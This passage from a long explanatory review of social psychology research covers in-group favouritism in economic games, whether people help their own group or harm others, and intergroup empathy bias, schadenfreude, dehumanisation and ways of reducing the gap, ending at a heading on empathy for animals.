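To separate the two explanations, researchers vary what the other person knows. Suppose Anna and Ben both belong to the Klee group. In one condition, both know they share a group. In the other, only Anna knows. If Anna favours Ben because his success reflects well on her group, she should favour him equally in both conditions. If she favours him because she expects him to favour her or worries about her reputation, she should favour him much less when he doesn't know, because he then has no reason to favour her as a fellow member and can't think she let the group down.

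Jin and Yamagishi ran this test in 1997 with a prisoner's dilemma. Participants cooperated more with in-group members only when both players knew that they shared a group. When only the participant knew, cooperation did not differ significantly between in-group and out-group members. *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation* (Mifune and Yamagishi, 2015) found the same pattern among 92 non-students. When both players knew, participants who were more afraid of being judged negatively showed more favouritism, as one would expect if reputation matters.

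These results are hard for social identity theory to explain, but they are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because shared knowledge may also make cooperation more meaningful, as a present means more when the recipient knows who sent it. *Beyond Reciprocity* reports three experiments that tested this with games in which participants decided whether to trust someone with money. Participants knew exactly how often members of each group had repaid trust, and the rate was the same for both groups. They still preferred to trust in-group members, and the preference was stronger when they believed the other person knew about their shared membership.

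In these experiments, people favoured their group even when they had no reason to expect better treatment from it. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, distinguish caring more about in-group members' welfare from believing that they will behave better. Both seem to contribute to favouritism. The knowledge test alone can't show how much each matters, because a partner's knowledge may affect both.

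### The evidence across many experiments

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of experiments in which people could give something up to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with in-group than with out-group members, with an overall effect size of d = 0.32. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person paired with an in-group member would cooperate more than about 63 per cent of those paired with an out-group member, so the two sets of scores overlap a great deal.

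People favoured their own group more when participants' outcomes were tied together. In dictator games, one person divides money and the other receives a share, so the recipient cannot affect what the giver gets. Favouritism in these games was small (d = 0.19). In social dilemmas, where each person's outcome depends on what the others do, it was about twice as large (d = 0.42).

Balliet and colleagues also found more favouritism when both people knew they belonged to the same group than when only one knew. Favouritism was also stronger when people chose at the same time than when they took turns. Someone who must choose without seeing her partner's move has to guess what it will be, and the group label is one of the few clues she has.

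All three patterns favour bounded generalised reciprocity over social identity theory. But the comparison between types of game is not a randomised experiment, and games that tie outcomes together may differ from dictator games in other ways. Reciprocity also doesn't obviously explain the effect of 0.19. Yamagishi's supporters can say that people carry over a habit learned in real groups, where reputations matter, into a game where they don't. That is plausible, but so is the simpler view that people care slightly more about members of their own group.

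An experiment that directly changes people's expectations provides better evidence. *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, 2022) describes one by Misch, Paulus and Dunham with children and adults in the United States and Germany. Participants favoured their own minimal group less when the researchers led them to expect that they would later cooperate with members of the other group instead of their own. A social identity theorist could reply that the expected partners had become a new in-group. But if people redraw their groups according to whom they expect to work with, expected cooperation still explains much of the favouritism.

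*Group formation and the evolution of human social organization* (De Dreu, Gross and Romano, 2023) suggests that identifying with a group may be more a result of its members' cooperation than a cause of it. This would explain why, in some studies, how strongly people identify with their group doesn't predict how much they favour it. It can't easily explain why participants favour a group they have just joined, whose members have done nothing for them yet, unless they already expect group members to cooperate.

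### A stag hunt with Klee and Kandinsky

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player may refuse to cooperate out of greed or because she fears that her partner will exploit her. *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, 2026) uses a stag hunt to remove the greed motive. The game is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, but can each catch a hare alone.

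In their version, two players each chose A or B. If both chose A, each got 200 yen. A player who chose B got 100 yen whatever the other did, and a player who chose A alone got nothing. Nobody could gain by choosing B if their partner chose A, so the only reason to avoid A was doubt that the partner would choose it. On average, A paid more than B only if the partner was more than 50% likely to choose A.

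The researchers analysed the choices of 287 people in Japan. All believed their taste in paintings had put them in the Klee group. Each played once with a Klee member, once with a Kandinsky member and once with someone whose group neither player would learn. They also predicted what each partner would do.

| Partner | Chose A | Expected partner to choose A |
|---|---|---|
| In-group member | 78% | 81% |
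| Stranger of undisclosed group | 71% | 71% |
| Out-group member | 66% | 67% |

Participants' choices closely followed what they expected their partners to do. In a separate task, they divided money between themselves and each kind of partner, and their generosity did not predict whether they favoured their group in the stag hunt. These results support Yamagishi's view that people favour their own group partly because they trust it more. However, participants made their predictions after choosing, so some may have predicted whatever made their choice look sensible.

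Imagawa and colleagues unexpectedly found that people cooperated less with out-group members than with strangers. According to bounded generalised reciprocity, people should treat the two alike because both are outside the group, and earlier studies had mostly found that they do. Imagawa and colleagues say that no existing theory explains the difference and that it may be due to chance.

Participants may have treated the "stranger" as a possible member of their own group, since he was another participant in the same experiment and could have belonged to either group. If they thought the two equally likely and cooperated accordingly, about 72 per cent should have chosen A with him, halfway between 78 and 66, and 71 per cent did. This would explain the gap without any special distrust of the Kandinsky group. A partner from outside the experiment, who belonged to neither group, would make a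 better comparison.

### Helping one's own without harming others

In a 1999 article, the social psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued that attachment to one's own group doesn't require hostility towards other groups. People may trust and help members of their own group, and give them the benefit of the doubt, without wishing anyone else harm. Brewer thought the resulting discrimination could still be harmful. An employer who does favours only for people from his own town can shut everyone else out of good jobs without disliking any of them.

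Most experiments can't distinguish favouring one's own group from hostility to others, because any choice that puts one group ahead leaves the other behind. Even the boys who chose the largest gap between the groups in Tajfel's matrices only gave the out-group less and never took anything away from it.

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation*, designed a game in which helping and harming are separate choices. In a common version, two groups of three people play, and each person has ten tokens. The table shows how one token changes each person's payoff.

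| What a player does with a token | Player | Each other in-group member | Each out-group member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts it in the within-group pool | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Puts it in the between-group pool | +1 | +1 | −1 |

A player who contributes to either pool gives up one unit and raises her group's total from two units to three. The only difference is that contributing to the between-group pool also causes a loss to the other group.

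De Dreu and colleagues report that people contributed to the within-group pool in more than 20 experiments with this game across the United States, Europe and the Middle East. Contributions to the between-group pool were smaller and varied more between studies. So most people who make a sacrifice for their group prefer to do it without harming the other group, although some choose to harm it for no gain.

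Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018), in *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*, found that people gave less to their own group when the gift harmed another group. If people wanted their group to be ahead, they should have given more. The researchers randomly assigned 101 students to Team Triangle or Team Square and gave each ten units to keep, put in a pool for their own team or put in a pool for both teams. For some students, each unit they put in their own team's pool took half a unit from every member of the other team. These students put an average of 2.75 units in that pool, while those whose gifts did no harm put in 3.72. In a second experiment with 174 people, the averages were 2.74 and 3.56.

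The difference came from people classed as prosocial because they had tended to split points fairly with a stranger in an earlier task. Those who had put themselves first in that task gave about the same whether or not it hurt the other team. In this game, at least, people who were generally kinder to strangers were also more reluctant to help their team at others' expense.

Aaldering and colleagues also compared two possible reasons for giving, identification with the team and reciprocity. Students who identified more strongly with their team gave more in the second experiment (r = .27), but the first showed no such relationship (r = .09). Students who expected more from their teammates gave more in both (r = .41 and .60). This again favours reciprocity, though people often assume that others will do as they do, so the students may have based their expectations partly on what they had already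 decided to give.

Real groups have histories that Team Triangle lacks. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, had football fans and supporters of political parties play the game with the two pools. These players were also generally reluctant to harm the other side. In a second version, the between-group pool helped the other group instead of harming it. A player could then benefit everyone at no extra cost, so contributing only to her own group meant withholding free help from the other. More enmity between the groups led people to withhold this help, but it didn't lead them to do more active harm.

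### When people do harm other groups

Threat makes people more likely to harm an out-group. De Dreu and colleagues describe experiments in which people did more to hurt an out-group when it had more power to hurt them. In work by Mifune and colleagues, members of small groups struck first out of fear more than spite. The same concern that leads people to help their own group can lead them to do this kind of harm. If each side sees the other's precautions as a threat, this can start a fight that neither wanted.

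De Dreu and colleagues cite evidence that groups also reward members who are aggressive towards outsiders and choose them as leaders. A member with no strong feelings about outsiders could therefore still harm them to improve her standing in the group.

Scarcity also seems to matter. In some experiments, members of one group could pay to attack another group and take its money, while members of the other group could pay to defend themselves. When the researchers added uncertainty by putting any money that participants did not invest at risk of destruction, participants felt more stressed, and attacks became more intense and more successful.

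Because participants might have lost their money anyway, both attacking and defending became cheaper, but people didn't defend themselves more. The lower cost alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the attacks, and the results suggest that insecurity encourages aggression in particular. However, taking others' money is also a sensible response to the risk of losing one's own, and needn't involve hatred.

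This evidence narrows Sherif's explanation. People can favour their own group without competing for anything, but competition and scarcity can turn that favouritism into attack. De Dreu, Gross and Romano add that scarce resources can make one person's gain another's loss, while a shared threat from the environment can give people a reason to cooperate. At Robbers Cave, one group's gain was the other's loss during the tournament, but both groups had a reason to cooperate when their water failed.

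Moral disagreement may also make people hostile to an out-group. Weisel and Böhm found that people were generally reluctant to harm out-groups, except when the out-group was defined by its moral beliefs. Other researchers have found that people feel more negative about opponents on abortion or in politics than about members of rival universities or sports clubs. But these opponents also have a history of conflict, so it is unclear whether the moral difference itself causes the negative feelings.

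*Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* (Grigoryan, Seo and colleagues, 2023) tested this by creating moral groups with no history. The researchers told some participants that their three teammates used similar criteria to judge right and wrong and that the four members of the other group used different criteria. For other participants, the groups differed only in artistic taste or in how they estimated quantities. Each participant divided ten units among four options. The table shows the effect of each unit.

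| Option | Contributor | Each other in-group member | Each out-group member | Total for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Help own group | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Help own group and harm the other | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Help both groups | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 3.2 |

Without the option of helping both groups, a player who wants to help everyone might help only her own group and look more partial than she is. Including the other group only slightly reduces what each member of her own group gets, from 0.5 units to 0.4.

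Moral groups did no more harm than artistic groups. In the first main study, with 396 people, the moral groups put less into the harmful option than the artistic groups (d = −0.29), and more into helping their own group (d = 0.45) and into helping both (d = 0.25). But only the moral groups had filled in a questionnaire about morality, which may have reminded them to behave well. In the second study, with 350 people in the UK, everyone filled it in, and the differences were no longer significant. Members of the moral groups put an average of 0.97 of their ten units into the harmful option, compared with 1.01 for members of the artistic groups. Some of these harmful choices may have been due to confusion, because the researchers had to exclude a third of the people who completed the study for misunderstanding the rules.

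Grigoryan and colleagues pooled these studies with a smaller pilot and estimated the effect on harm at −0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.33 to 0.04). It therefore seems unlikely that merely knowing about a moral difference makes people more willing to hurt an out-group.

In the second study, the moral groups did favour their own side more. Their members rated their own group 19 points higher than the other on a 100-point scale, compared with 9 points in the artistic groups. Most of the extra gap came from warmer ratings of their own group (66 in the moral groups, 59 in the artistic ones), while ratings of the other group barely differed (48 and 49). However, members of moral groups trusted the other group slightly less (d = −0.22).

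Grigoryan and colleagues conclude that people probably turn hostile over a moral difference only when it comes with some kind of threat. Their participants knew only that the other group used "different criteria", which could mean almost anything and had no effect on their own lives. People who disagree about abortion, by contrast, want laws that can't both exist, so each side can see the other's success as a threat to the society it wants.

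## Do people feel less for members of other groups, and can that change?

Experiments that measure how people share out money and tokens show whom they favour, but not what they feel. Intergroup empathy bias is the tendency to feel more for the suffering of in-group members than for the same suffering in out-group members. People sometimes feel the opposite of what an out-group member feels, either pleasure at that person's misfortune (schadenfreude) or displeasure at their good fortune (Glückschmerz).

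### Pleasure at a rival's misfortune

Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014), in *Their pain gives us pleasure*, assigned people to newly invented teams so nobody had a grudge or a stereotype about the other side. The five experiments had almost 500 participants, according to *Schadenfreude in Gaza*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of the research team. Participants reported how they felt about good and bad things that happened to individual members of each team. These events had nothing to do with the competition and did not affect the participants.

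When the teams were competing, participants felt worse about misfortunes and better about good luck when these happened to teammates. They also reported more pleasure at the rival team's misfortunes (schadenfreude) and more displeasure at its good luck (Glückschmerz).

Such a gap could come from unusual warmth towards the in-group or from coldness towards the out-group. To find out which, the researchers added people who belonged to neither team. The comparison suggested that the gap came mostly from antipathy towards rivals. This can be reconciled with the games in which most players helped their own group without harming the other. Cikara and colleagues had put their teams in direct competition, and it takes less ill will to enjoy a rival's bad luck than to pay to cause it.

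Participants' pleasure in a rival team's misfortunes didn't fade when they learned that the team had fallen behind, or even that it was no longer a threat. This suggests that the pleasure doesn't come just from fear of losing. The gap between their feelings for the two teams did shrink when the researchers used a diagram of social networks to make the teams look less like solid, separate units. Perhaps people respond to a rival as a representative of his team, and find this harder when the team looks like a loose collection of individuals.

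A South African experiment from 2023, *(Not) part of the team*, gives an idea of how common these feelings are. About 60 participants learned about things that happened to members of their own team, the Eagles, and a rival team, the Leopards. They felt better about Leopards' physical pain than about Eagles' pain. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the published statistics imply that about nine in ten participants did so, about seven in ten felt better about Leopards' emotional distress than about Eagles' distress, and about three-quarters felt sorrier about Leopards' good fortune than about Eagles' good fortune. These figures include anyone who felt even slightly less bad about a rival's pain, so they don't mean that nine in ten people were delighted by it.

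People expect others to have these biases too. Tompkins, Vasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations of Intergroup Empathy Bias Emerge by Early Childhood*, told stories about two groups to 356 American children aged 3 to 12 and 262 adults. At every age, participants predicted that the characters would feel more for their own group. When the groups disliked each other, adults and children aged 9 to 12 also expected characters to feel pleasure when a member of the other group was hurt, while children aged 3 to 5 generally expected them to feel bad. Children may therefore learn about group loyalty before they learn that people can enjoy an enemy's pain, although their predictions about characters may differ from what they feel themselves.

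Cikara (2015), in *Intergroup Schadenfreude*, suggests that repeatedly feeling pleasure when members of a threatening group suffer could make people more willing to join in violence against that group. Most people are averse to hurting others, but they may learn to associate the group's pain with reward, which could weaken that aversion. In brain-imaging studies, people with more activity in a reward-related region when rivals suffered were also more willing to harm them. This finding fits Cikara's proposal, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people who already hate a group both enjoy its suffering and want to add to it.

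### Taking a shock for a rival fan

Feelings about a rival would matter less if people helped him anyway. *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences* (2010), by Hein, Silani and colleagues, tested whether they do by letting football fans take painful shocks on another man's behalf. According to Big Think, the researchers recruited 16 men from a fan club in Zurich, and each met a supporter of his own team and supporters of its main rival. He then lay in a scanner while a fellow fan or a rival fan, both working with the experimenters, appeared to receive shocks.

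The participant could take half of the other man's shock himself, watch a football video while the other man got all of it, or watch him suffer. Across 144 decisions, the men offered to help fellow fans significantly more often than rivals, though the difference was not huge. They chose to watch the other man suffer only nine times.

Men whose left anterior insula responded more strongly to a fellow fan's pain were more willing to share it, according to *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*. A rival fan's pain produced more activity in the right ventral striatum, a region that often responds to rewards. Men with more activity in part of this region were less likely to help the rival, as were men who thought badly of him.

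Helping meant accepting real pain, so this is better evidence about behaviour than a questionnaire. But 16 people are far too few to measure how closely brain activity and helping are related. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about .50 to be statistically significant, so any significant result is likely to overstate the true correlation. The striatum also responds to many things besides pleasure, so a man who refused to help a rival may have enjoyed the rival's pain or may have been looking forward to the video.

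### When the gap does not appear

Some experiments find no gap. Cikara and colleagues mention two studies, by Dovidio and colleagues (2004) and Stürmer and colleagues (2006), in which people reported about as much empathy for racial or ethnic out-groups as for their own group. Cikara and colleagues suspect that participants were unwilling to admit a racial bias, since other research has found that people help racial out-groups less and show weaker bodily responses to their pain.

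Čolić (2023), in *Intergroup Empathy*, tested this explanation with football fans, who feel little pressure to hide their dislike of a rival club. She first reviewed the literature and found that studies of brain responses always reported a bias, but studies of what people said or did often didn't. She then ran four experiments. In two, which adapted the usual laboratory tasks for a much larger sample, fans judged pain without any context and showed no bias. The other two used more complex scenes, including everyday misfortunes and fouls during a match, and fans showed a bias only when the scene was directly related to their identity as supporters.

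Football fans who know that a man supports the rival club still judge his pain normally when football is irrelevant, which is strong evidence against a general insensitivity to outsiders' pain. Other findings also suggest that group identity affects how people judge pain only when it is on their minds. *Free Your Mind*, a review of research on conflict, describes a study in which both Israelis and Palestinians rated their own group's pain as worse when the researchers drew attention to the victim's group.

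But participants in the experiments with invented teams showed a bias even about events unrelated to the competition. The competition may have kept their team identity in mind throughout the session, whereas football fans spend most of the day thinking about other things. *Behavioral Investigation of the Influence of Social Categorization on Empathy for Pain* (Montalan, Lelard and colleagues, 2012) also found a bias with arbitrary groups, possibly for a similar reason. Participants judged pictures of hands and feet in painful situations from their own perspective, an in-group member's and an out-group member's, so the task kept reminding them of the groups.

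### What brain scans add

Researchers have run dozens of small brain-scanning studies on this subject, and the results often conflict. For example, Cikara and colleagues cite one in which White participants' pain-related regions responded more to White than to Asian faces, and another in which similar regions responded equally to White and Black victims. Researchers have also run three meta-analyses to find regions that appear consistently across studies.

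*The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* (Merritt, MacCormack and colleagues, 2021) and *Neural basis of in-group bias and prejudices* (Saarinen, Jääskeläinen and colleagues, 2021) included many kinds of task, such as looking at faces. *The functional brain networks of intergroup empathy bias* (Sun, Zhou and Jiang, 2025) included only empathy tasks, nearly all of them about physical pain.

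| | Merritt and colleagues | Saarinen and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 50 studies | 87 datasets, 2,328 people | 19 studies, 577 people |
| Where responses to the groups differed | In empathy tasks, medial prefrontal cortex (stronger for in-group) and areas linked to control and movement (stronger for out-group) | Medial prefrontal cortex, insula, cerebellum and others, mostly depending on the task and type of group | Left anterior insula and medial prefrontal cortex (stronger for in-group) |
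| Arbitrary or non-racial groups | Not analysed separately | Arbitrary groups: cingulate cortex only | Non-racial groups: nothing consistent in five experiments |

All three found differences in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is often active when people think about others' thoughts and feelings. The results are less clear for the anterior insula, the region whose activity first suggested that people share others' pain. When Merritt and colleagues combined every kind of task, the insula responded more to the in-group in some studies and more to the out-group in others, and the stronger response to the out-group was more consistent on the right side. They suggest that out-group members may attract attention because they are less familiar. In studies of empathy between racial groups, the right insula responded more to the in-group, but Sun and colleagues found this only on the left.

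"Consistent" also means less here than it seems, because Sun and colleagues left out studies that didn't report the location of a significant difference between in-group and out-group. Their method compares locations, so a study that found no difference couldn't count against the bias. The method can identify where differences tend to occur when researchers find them, but not how often they find them or how large they are. If researchers who scan 20 people and find nothing are less likely to publish, that may also partly explain why brain studies seem to find a bias every time and behavioural studies don't.

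The scans also don't show what people will do. Merritt and colleagues warn that their results don't establish that brain activity causes biased behaviour. The study of football fans comes closer, since the researchers measured both brain activity and helping, but a correlation among 16 men can't settle the question. Scans support the claim that people process in-group and out-group suffering somewhat differently, especially across racial lines, but they are poor evidence of how much less people care about the out-group.

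### Parochial empathy

In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) proposed that people's willingness to harm outsiders depends on the difference between their empathy for the in-group and for the out-group, rather than on how empathetic they are overall. They called this difference parochial empathy.

Suppose Erik and Nina rate their empathy for other people's misfortunes from 0 to 10. Erik scores 9 for his own group and 4 for refugees, and Nina scores 5 for both. Erik has more empathy on average, but he has a five-point gap between the two groups and Nina has none. According to Bruneau and colleagues, Erik is more likely than Nina to oppose helping refugees.

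They tested this with Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' attitudes to refugees and Greeks' attitudes to Germans. In all three, people with more empathy for the out-group were more willing to help it and less willing to see it harmed. When the researchers held empathy for the out-group constant, people with more empathy for their own group were less willing to help the out-group and more accepting of harm to it. These results held when the researchers also controlled for how much empathic concern people reported in general.

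The pattern is more convincing because it appeared in three quite different conflicts. But the studies didn't change anyone's empathy, so they can't show that caring about compatriots makes people hostile to foreigners. Seeing two groups as enemies may lead people both to feel more for their own side and to support harming the other. The result also compares people with equal empathy for the out-group, so it doesn't mean that empathy for one's own group is always harmful. In everyday life, someone who feels strongly for compatriots may often feel strongly for foreigners too.

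Even so, the finding matters for anyone trying to reduce conflict. A course that raised Erik's empathy for everyone by one point wouldn't change his gap, and one that mostly taught him to feel for people he already cared about would widen it.

### Seeing outsiders as less than human

Dehumanisation means regarding people as less than fully human, for example by likening them to animals or machines or denying that they have human rights. *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality* lists it among the processes that can block empathy before it starts. If someone believes that members of another group feel grief or humiliation less deeply than members of his own, he may see less suffering to respond to.

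Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) measured dehumanization directly in *The Ascent of Man*. They showed people the familiar drawing of an ape turning step by step into an upright human and asked them to place various groups on a 100-point scale beneath it. On average, Americans placed Arabs and Muslims more than ten points below Americans. People who placed a group lower were also more supportive of treating it harshly, even after the researchers accounted for ordinary dislike of the group.

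The weaker response in the medial prefrontal cortex to out-group members might be a milder version of the same thing, because it could mean that people think less about outsiders' thoughts. But difficulty, unfamiliarity or lack of interest could explain the weaker response just as well.

Dehumanisation also can't explain the whole gap. Schadenfreude depends on believing that the victim suffers. A fan who is pleased that a rival is heartbroken understands what the rival feels, and people who set out to humiliate their enemies must think them capable of shame. Some of the worst treatment of out-groups may therefore come from people who see them as human and hate them. It is also unclear whether seeing a group as less than human makes its suffering easier to ignore, or whether people come to see the group that way because they want to ignore its suffering.

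### A limit or a choice?

The second possibility is close to the view of psychologist Jamil Zaki. In *Empathy: A motivated account* (2014), he argued that people often avoid or seek empathy depending on what they want. They may avoid it because it hurts, could take their time or money, or would get in the way of competing. They may seek it because it feels good, brings them closer to others or makes them look kind. To control how much they feel, people can stay away from a situation, focus on something else or think about it differently. Someone who doesn't want to feel for a beggar can cross the road, look at her phone or tell herself that he would spend any money she gave him on drink.

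On this account, people feel less for outsiders largely because they have fewer reasons to want to feel for them. Alternatively, people may find it hard to do so, perhaps because outsiders' expressions are harder to read or because human empathy evolved for small groups. If this were a fixed limit, trying harder shouldn't help.

There is some evidence that trying to empathise helps. In a study described in *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain*, people deliberately tried to empathise with the emotions on others' faces, and their brain responses showed no racial bias. Schumann, Zaki and Dweck (2014) found that people who had just read that empathy can be developed spent longer listening to an emotional story from someone of another race than people who had read that empathy is fixed. A few minutes' reading can't have increased anyone's capacity for empathy, so it must have changed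 how much effort they made.

Empathy also depends on how people judge the sufferer. *Empathic Neural Responses Predict Group Allegiance* notes that observers show a weaker brain response to a person's pain when they think he has cheated in a game or hear that he is being paid a lot to endure it. These beliefs weaken the response without changing observers' ability to perceive pain.

Other evidence fits less well with the idea that empathy is a choice. *The Impact of Incidental Fear on Empathy Towards In-Group and Out-Group Pain* (2025) reports that briefly frightening Chinese participants with unpleasant pictures of animals reduced their empathy for the pain of people of another race. A second experiment found similar effects when the groups were students from the participants' own school and another school. The participants probably didn't decide to care less because of the pictures. Fear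 might still have motivated them to protect themselves, but they wouldn't have chosen that motive and probably wouldn't have noticed it.

Empathy for outsiders may also take more effort. In the studies that Merritt and colleagues combined, it was associated with activity in brain regions linked to deliberate control. The extra effort would explain why people can empathise with outsiders when asked to but often don't unprompted.

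People also learn habits of empathy from others. The 2024 study *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* found that people who watched others respond to pain with a lot of empathy began to give higher empathy ratings, while those who watched unempathetic people gave lower ones. Someone who grows up among people indifferent to a neighbouring group's troubles could learn the same indifference without having a reason to avoid empathy.

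People can probably feel for outsiders in most cases, but they need more of a reason to than they do with their own group. The gap doesn't look like a fixed limit, but calling it a choice is misleading, because fear, habit and competition can change it without anyone intending it.

### Help from an unexpected person

One such reason is kindness from a member of the other group. In *How learning shapes the empathic brain* (2016), Hein, Engelmann and colleagues studied 40 Swiss men, some of whom received help from a man with a typical Balkan name. People of Balkan descent are a large minority in Switzerland, and the participants had a lower opinion of the Balkan men they met than of the Swiss men.

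The researchers first scanned each participant's brain while he watched a Swiss man and a Balkan man receive painful shocks. The participant then faced 20 painful shocks, but another man could cancel each one by giving up five Swiss francs. This helper cancelled 15 of them. The helper had a Balkan name for half of the participants, chosen at random, and a Swiss name for the others. Finally, each participant watched a new Swiss man and a new Balkan man receive shocks.

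At the start, the men's left anterior insula responded more to the Swiss man's pain than to the Balkan man's. After the Balkan man helped them, their response to a different Balkan man's pain rose, and the difference disappeared. It remained in men who received the same amount of help from the Swiss man. Relief or good mood can't explain this, because both sets of men avoided the same number of shocks. Gratitude to the helper isn't enough to explain it either, because they watched a different man afterwards.

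The researchers explain the result with a standard model of learning, in which people change their expectations in proportion to how surprised they are:

change in expectation = 0.3 × (outcome − expectation)

They measured expectations on a scale from 6 to 54 and counted each act of help as 54. If a participant expects 40 from a Swiss man and 25 from a Balkan man, the Swiss man's first act of help raises the expectation of him by 0.3 × (54 − 40) = 4.2 points. The Balkan man's first act raises it by 0.3 × (54 − 25) = 8.7 points, and his second by 6.1. Help therefore raises expectations more when it comes from someone who seemed unlikely to give it, and most of the rise comes from the early acts.

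Participants with stronger surprise-related brain activity in the first five trials showed a larger increase in their response to out-group pain. Hein and colleagues say that this activity explained 62.5 per cent of the variation between participants, but their test statistics imply about 39 per cent. They also conclude that one or two good experiences may be enough to predict the change. That conclusion rests on results close to the usual threshold for significance in only 20 men, so the exact number of experiences is unreliable.

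The larger problem is that the researchers measured a brain response, not whether the men would help anyone. They also didn't test whether the change lasted beyond the session. Because the men were randomly assigned, the study provides fairly convincing evidence that unexpected help changed how they responded to other members of the group. But it doesn't show that someone helped by one immigrant will later do more for another.

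### Taking an outsider's perspective

Perspective taking is the most obvious remedy, and it has changed recommendations for pain treatment. In a 2011 study by Drwecki and colleagues, White participants felt more concern for injured White patients than for Black ones and recommended more pain relief for them. Among participants asked to imagine how each patient's pain affected his life, the difference in recommended treatment was up to 55 per cent smaller than among those who received no such instruction. However, the patients appeared on video, and a tired nurse with many patients may not stop to imagine each one's life.

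The effect of perspective-taking can depend on which group does it. In *The power of being heard*, Bruneau and Saxe (2012) paired White Americans with Mexican immigrants, and Israelis with Palestinians, for short online exchanges. One person described the hardships of life in their society, and the other summarised them. White Americans and Israelis felt more positive towards the other group after summarising, while Mexican immigrants and Palestinians felt more positive after being listened to. This may be because people in the weaker group already know a lot about how the stronger group sees things and have less experience of being heard.

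Perspective taking can also backfire. In *From Glue to Gasoline* (2013), Pierce, Kilduff and colleagues found that taking a competitor's perspective made people more willing to treat him unethically. Thinking about what a rival wants may remind people that he is planning to beat them. This would explain why perspective taking can make negotiators more dishonest even though it can make nurses more generous.

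### Contact

Psychologists have long hoped that people from different groups would come to like each other if they met. In an influential meta-analysis of early research, 94 per cent of studies found that people with more contact were less prejudiced. But most of that research was about pleasant contact, often in programmes designed to go well.

*Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of both good and bad encounters between groups, with 238 samples and 152,985 people. People with more good contact were less prejudiced and people with more bad contact were more prejudiced, but the association was significantly stronger for bad contact.

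This could be because people can avoid those they dislike. Suppose Maria's first conversation with an immigrant is unpleasant. If she then avoids immigrants, that conversation remains her only evidence. If it had gone well, she would probably have talked to more immigrants, and her opinion would have come to reflect a mixture of people. This can happen even if Maria gives no extra weight to bad experiences, as long as she is free to avoid more of them. As this explanation predicts, Paolini and colleagues found that the effect of bad contact exceeded that of good contact by more when people could choose whether to meet and were motivated not to.

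Contact can still reduce prejudice overall, because people generally report more good encounters than bad ones. If a bad encounter did twice as much harm as a good one did good, contact would reduce prejudice as long as more than two-thirds of encounters were good. Contact should also be safer where people can't easily walk away after a bad start, as in a shared classroom or workplace, unless they keep having bad experiences there.

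Much of this evidence compares people who have had different amounts of contact, so part of the association between contact and prejudice may arise because prejudiced people avoid contact or see hostility where others wouldn't. Prejudice also differs from a lack of empathy, since someone can have a low opinion of a group and still pity an injured member of it.

Fewer studies have measured empathy directly. Cao and colleagues (2015) reported that racial bias in brain responses to pain was smaller among people who had more contact with the other race, but they scanned only 30 people. Malhotra and Liyanage (2005) provide more useful evidence from young Sri Lankans who had attended a four-day workshop with members of other ethnic groups during the civil war. A year later, the participants reported more empathy for the other groups than people who hadn't attended, and gave more money to help poor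 children from those groups. The participants may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, few studies have found a lasting change in feeling together with a change in giving.

### Should people rely on empathy at all?

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks attempts to widen empathy, by which he mostly means experience sharing, are largely misguided. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares empathy to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He argues that people point it at those who are close, attractive or similar to them, and that it can't take in large numbers of people. He recommends "rational compassion" instead, which combines concern for others with reasoning about how to help them.

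Batson, Klein and colleagues (1995) provided some of the best evidence for his case. Their participants heard an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and could move her up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About three-quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective.

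Bloom also argues that feeling for victims can make people cruel to others. Buffone and Poulin (2014) told participants about a student with money troubles who was competing for a prize. Participants who felt for her chose to give her opponent a larger amount of painfully hot sauce, although he had done nothing wrong. The finding that people with more empathy for their own group were more accepting of harm to outsiders is consistent with this.

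Zaki replied that Bloom treats empathy as more automatic and less changeable than it is. If people can choose whom they empathise with, empathy's usual bias is not a reason to give it up. Bruneau and colleagues' results also support this reply, because people with more empathy for the out-group were less willing to harm it. Defenders of empathy also doubt that reasoning alone would get many people to help, since someone can accept that distant strangers matter as much as neighbours and still do nothing for them.

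Part of this dispute is about words, because Bloom wants to keep what psychologists call empathic concern. The harder problem for him is that concern may be no fairer than experience sharing. Batson's participants moved Sheri up the list because they felt concerned for her, rather than because they felt ill themselves, and readers of the Kayla article felt more concern for a dog than for a student. If concern is just as selective, rational compassion has to depend mostly on reasoning.

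Reasoning can partly correct for empathy's bias. The waiting list in Batson's experiment was fair until participants had the chance to override it, and hospitals don't normally let whoever has just met a patient decide the order. But somebody had to care about sick children in general to set up the list. Bloom has good support for his claim that people shouldn't use their feelings to choose between sufferers, but less evidence that they would help as much without those feelings.

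## Why do people care more about some animals than others?

The rivals and foreigners in those experiments were still human, so animals allow a much wider test of similarity. A chimpanzee has hands, a face and recognisable moods, while an earthworm has none of these. If people feel more for those who resemble them, they should care more about the chimpanzee than the earthworm.

### Fifty-two species in pairs

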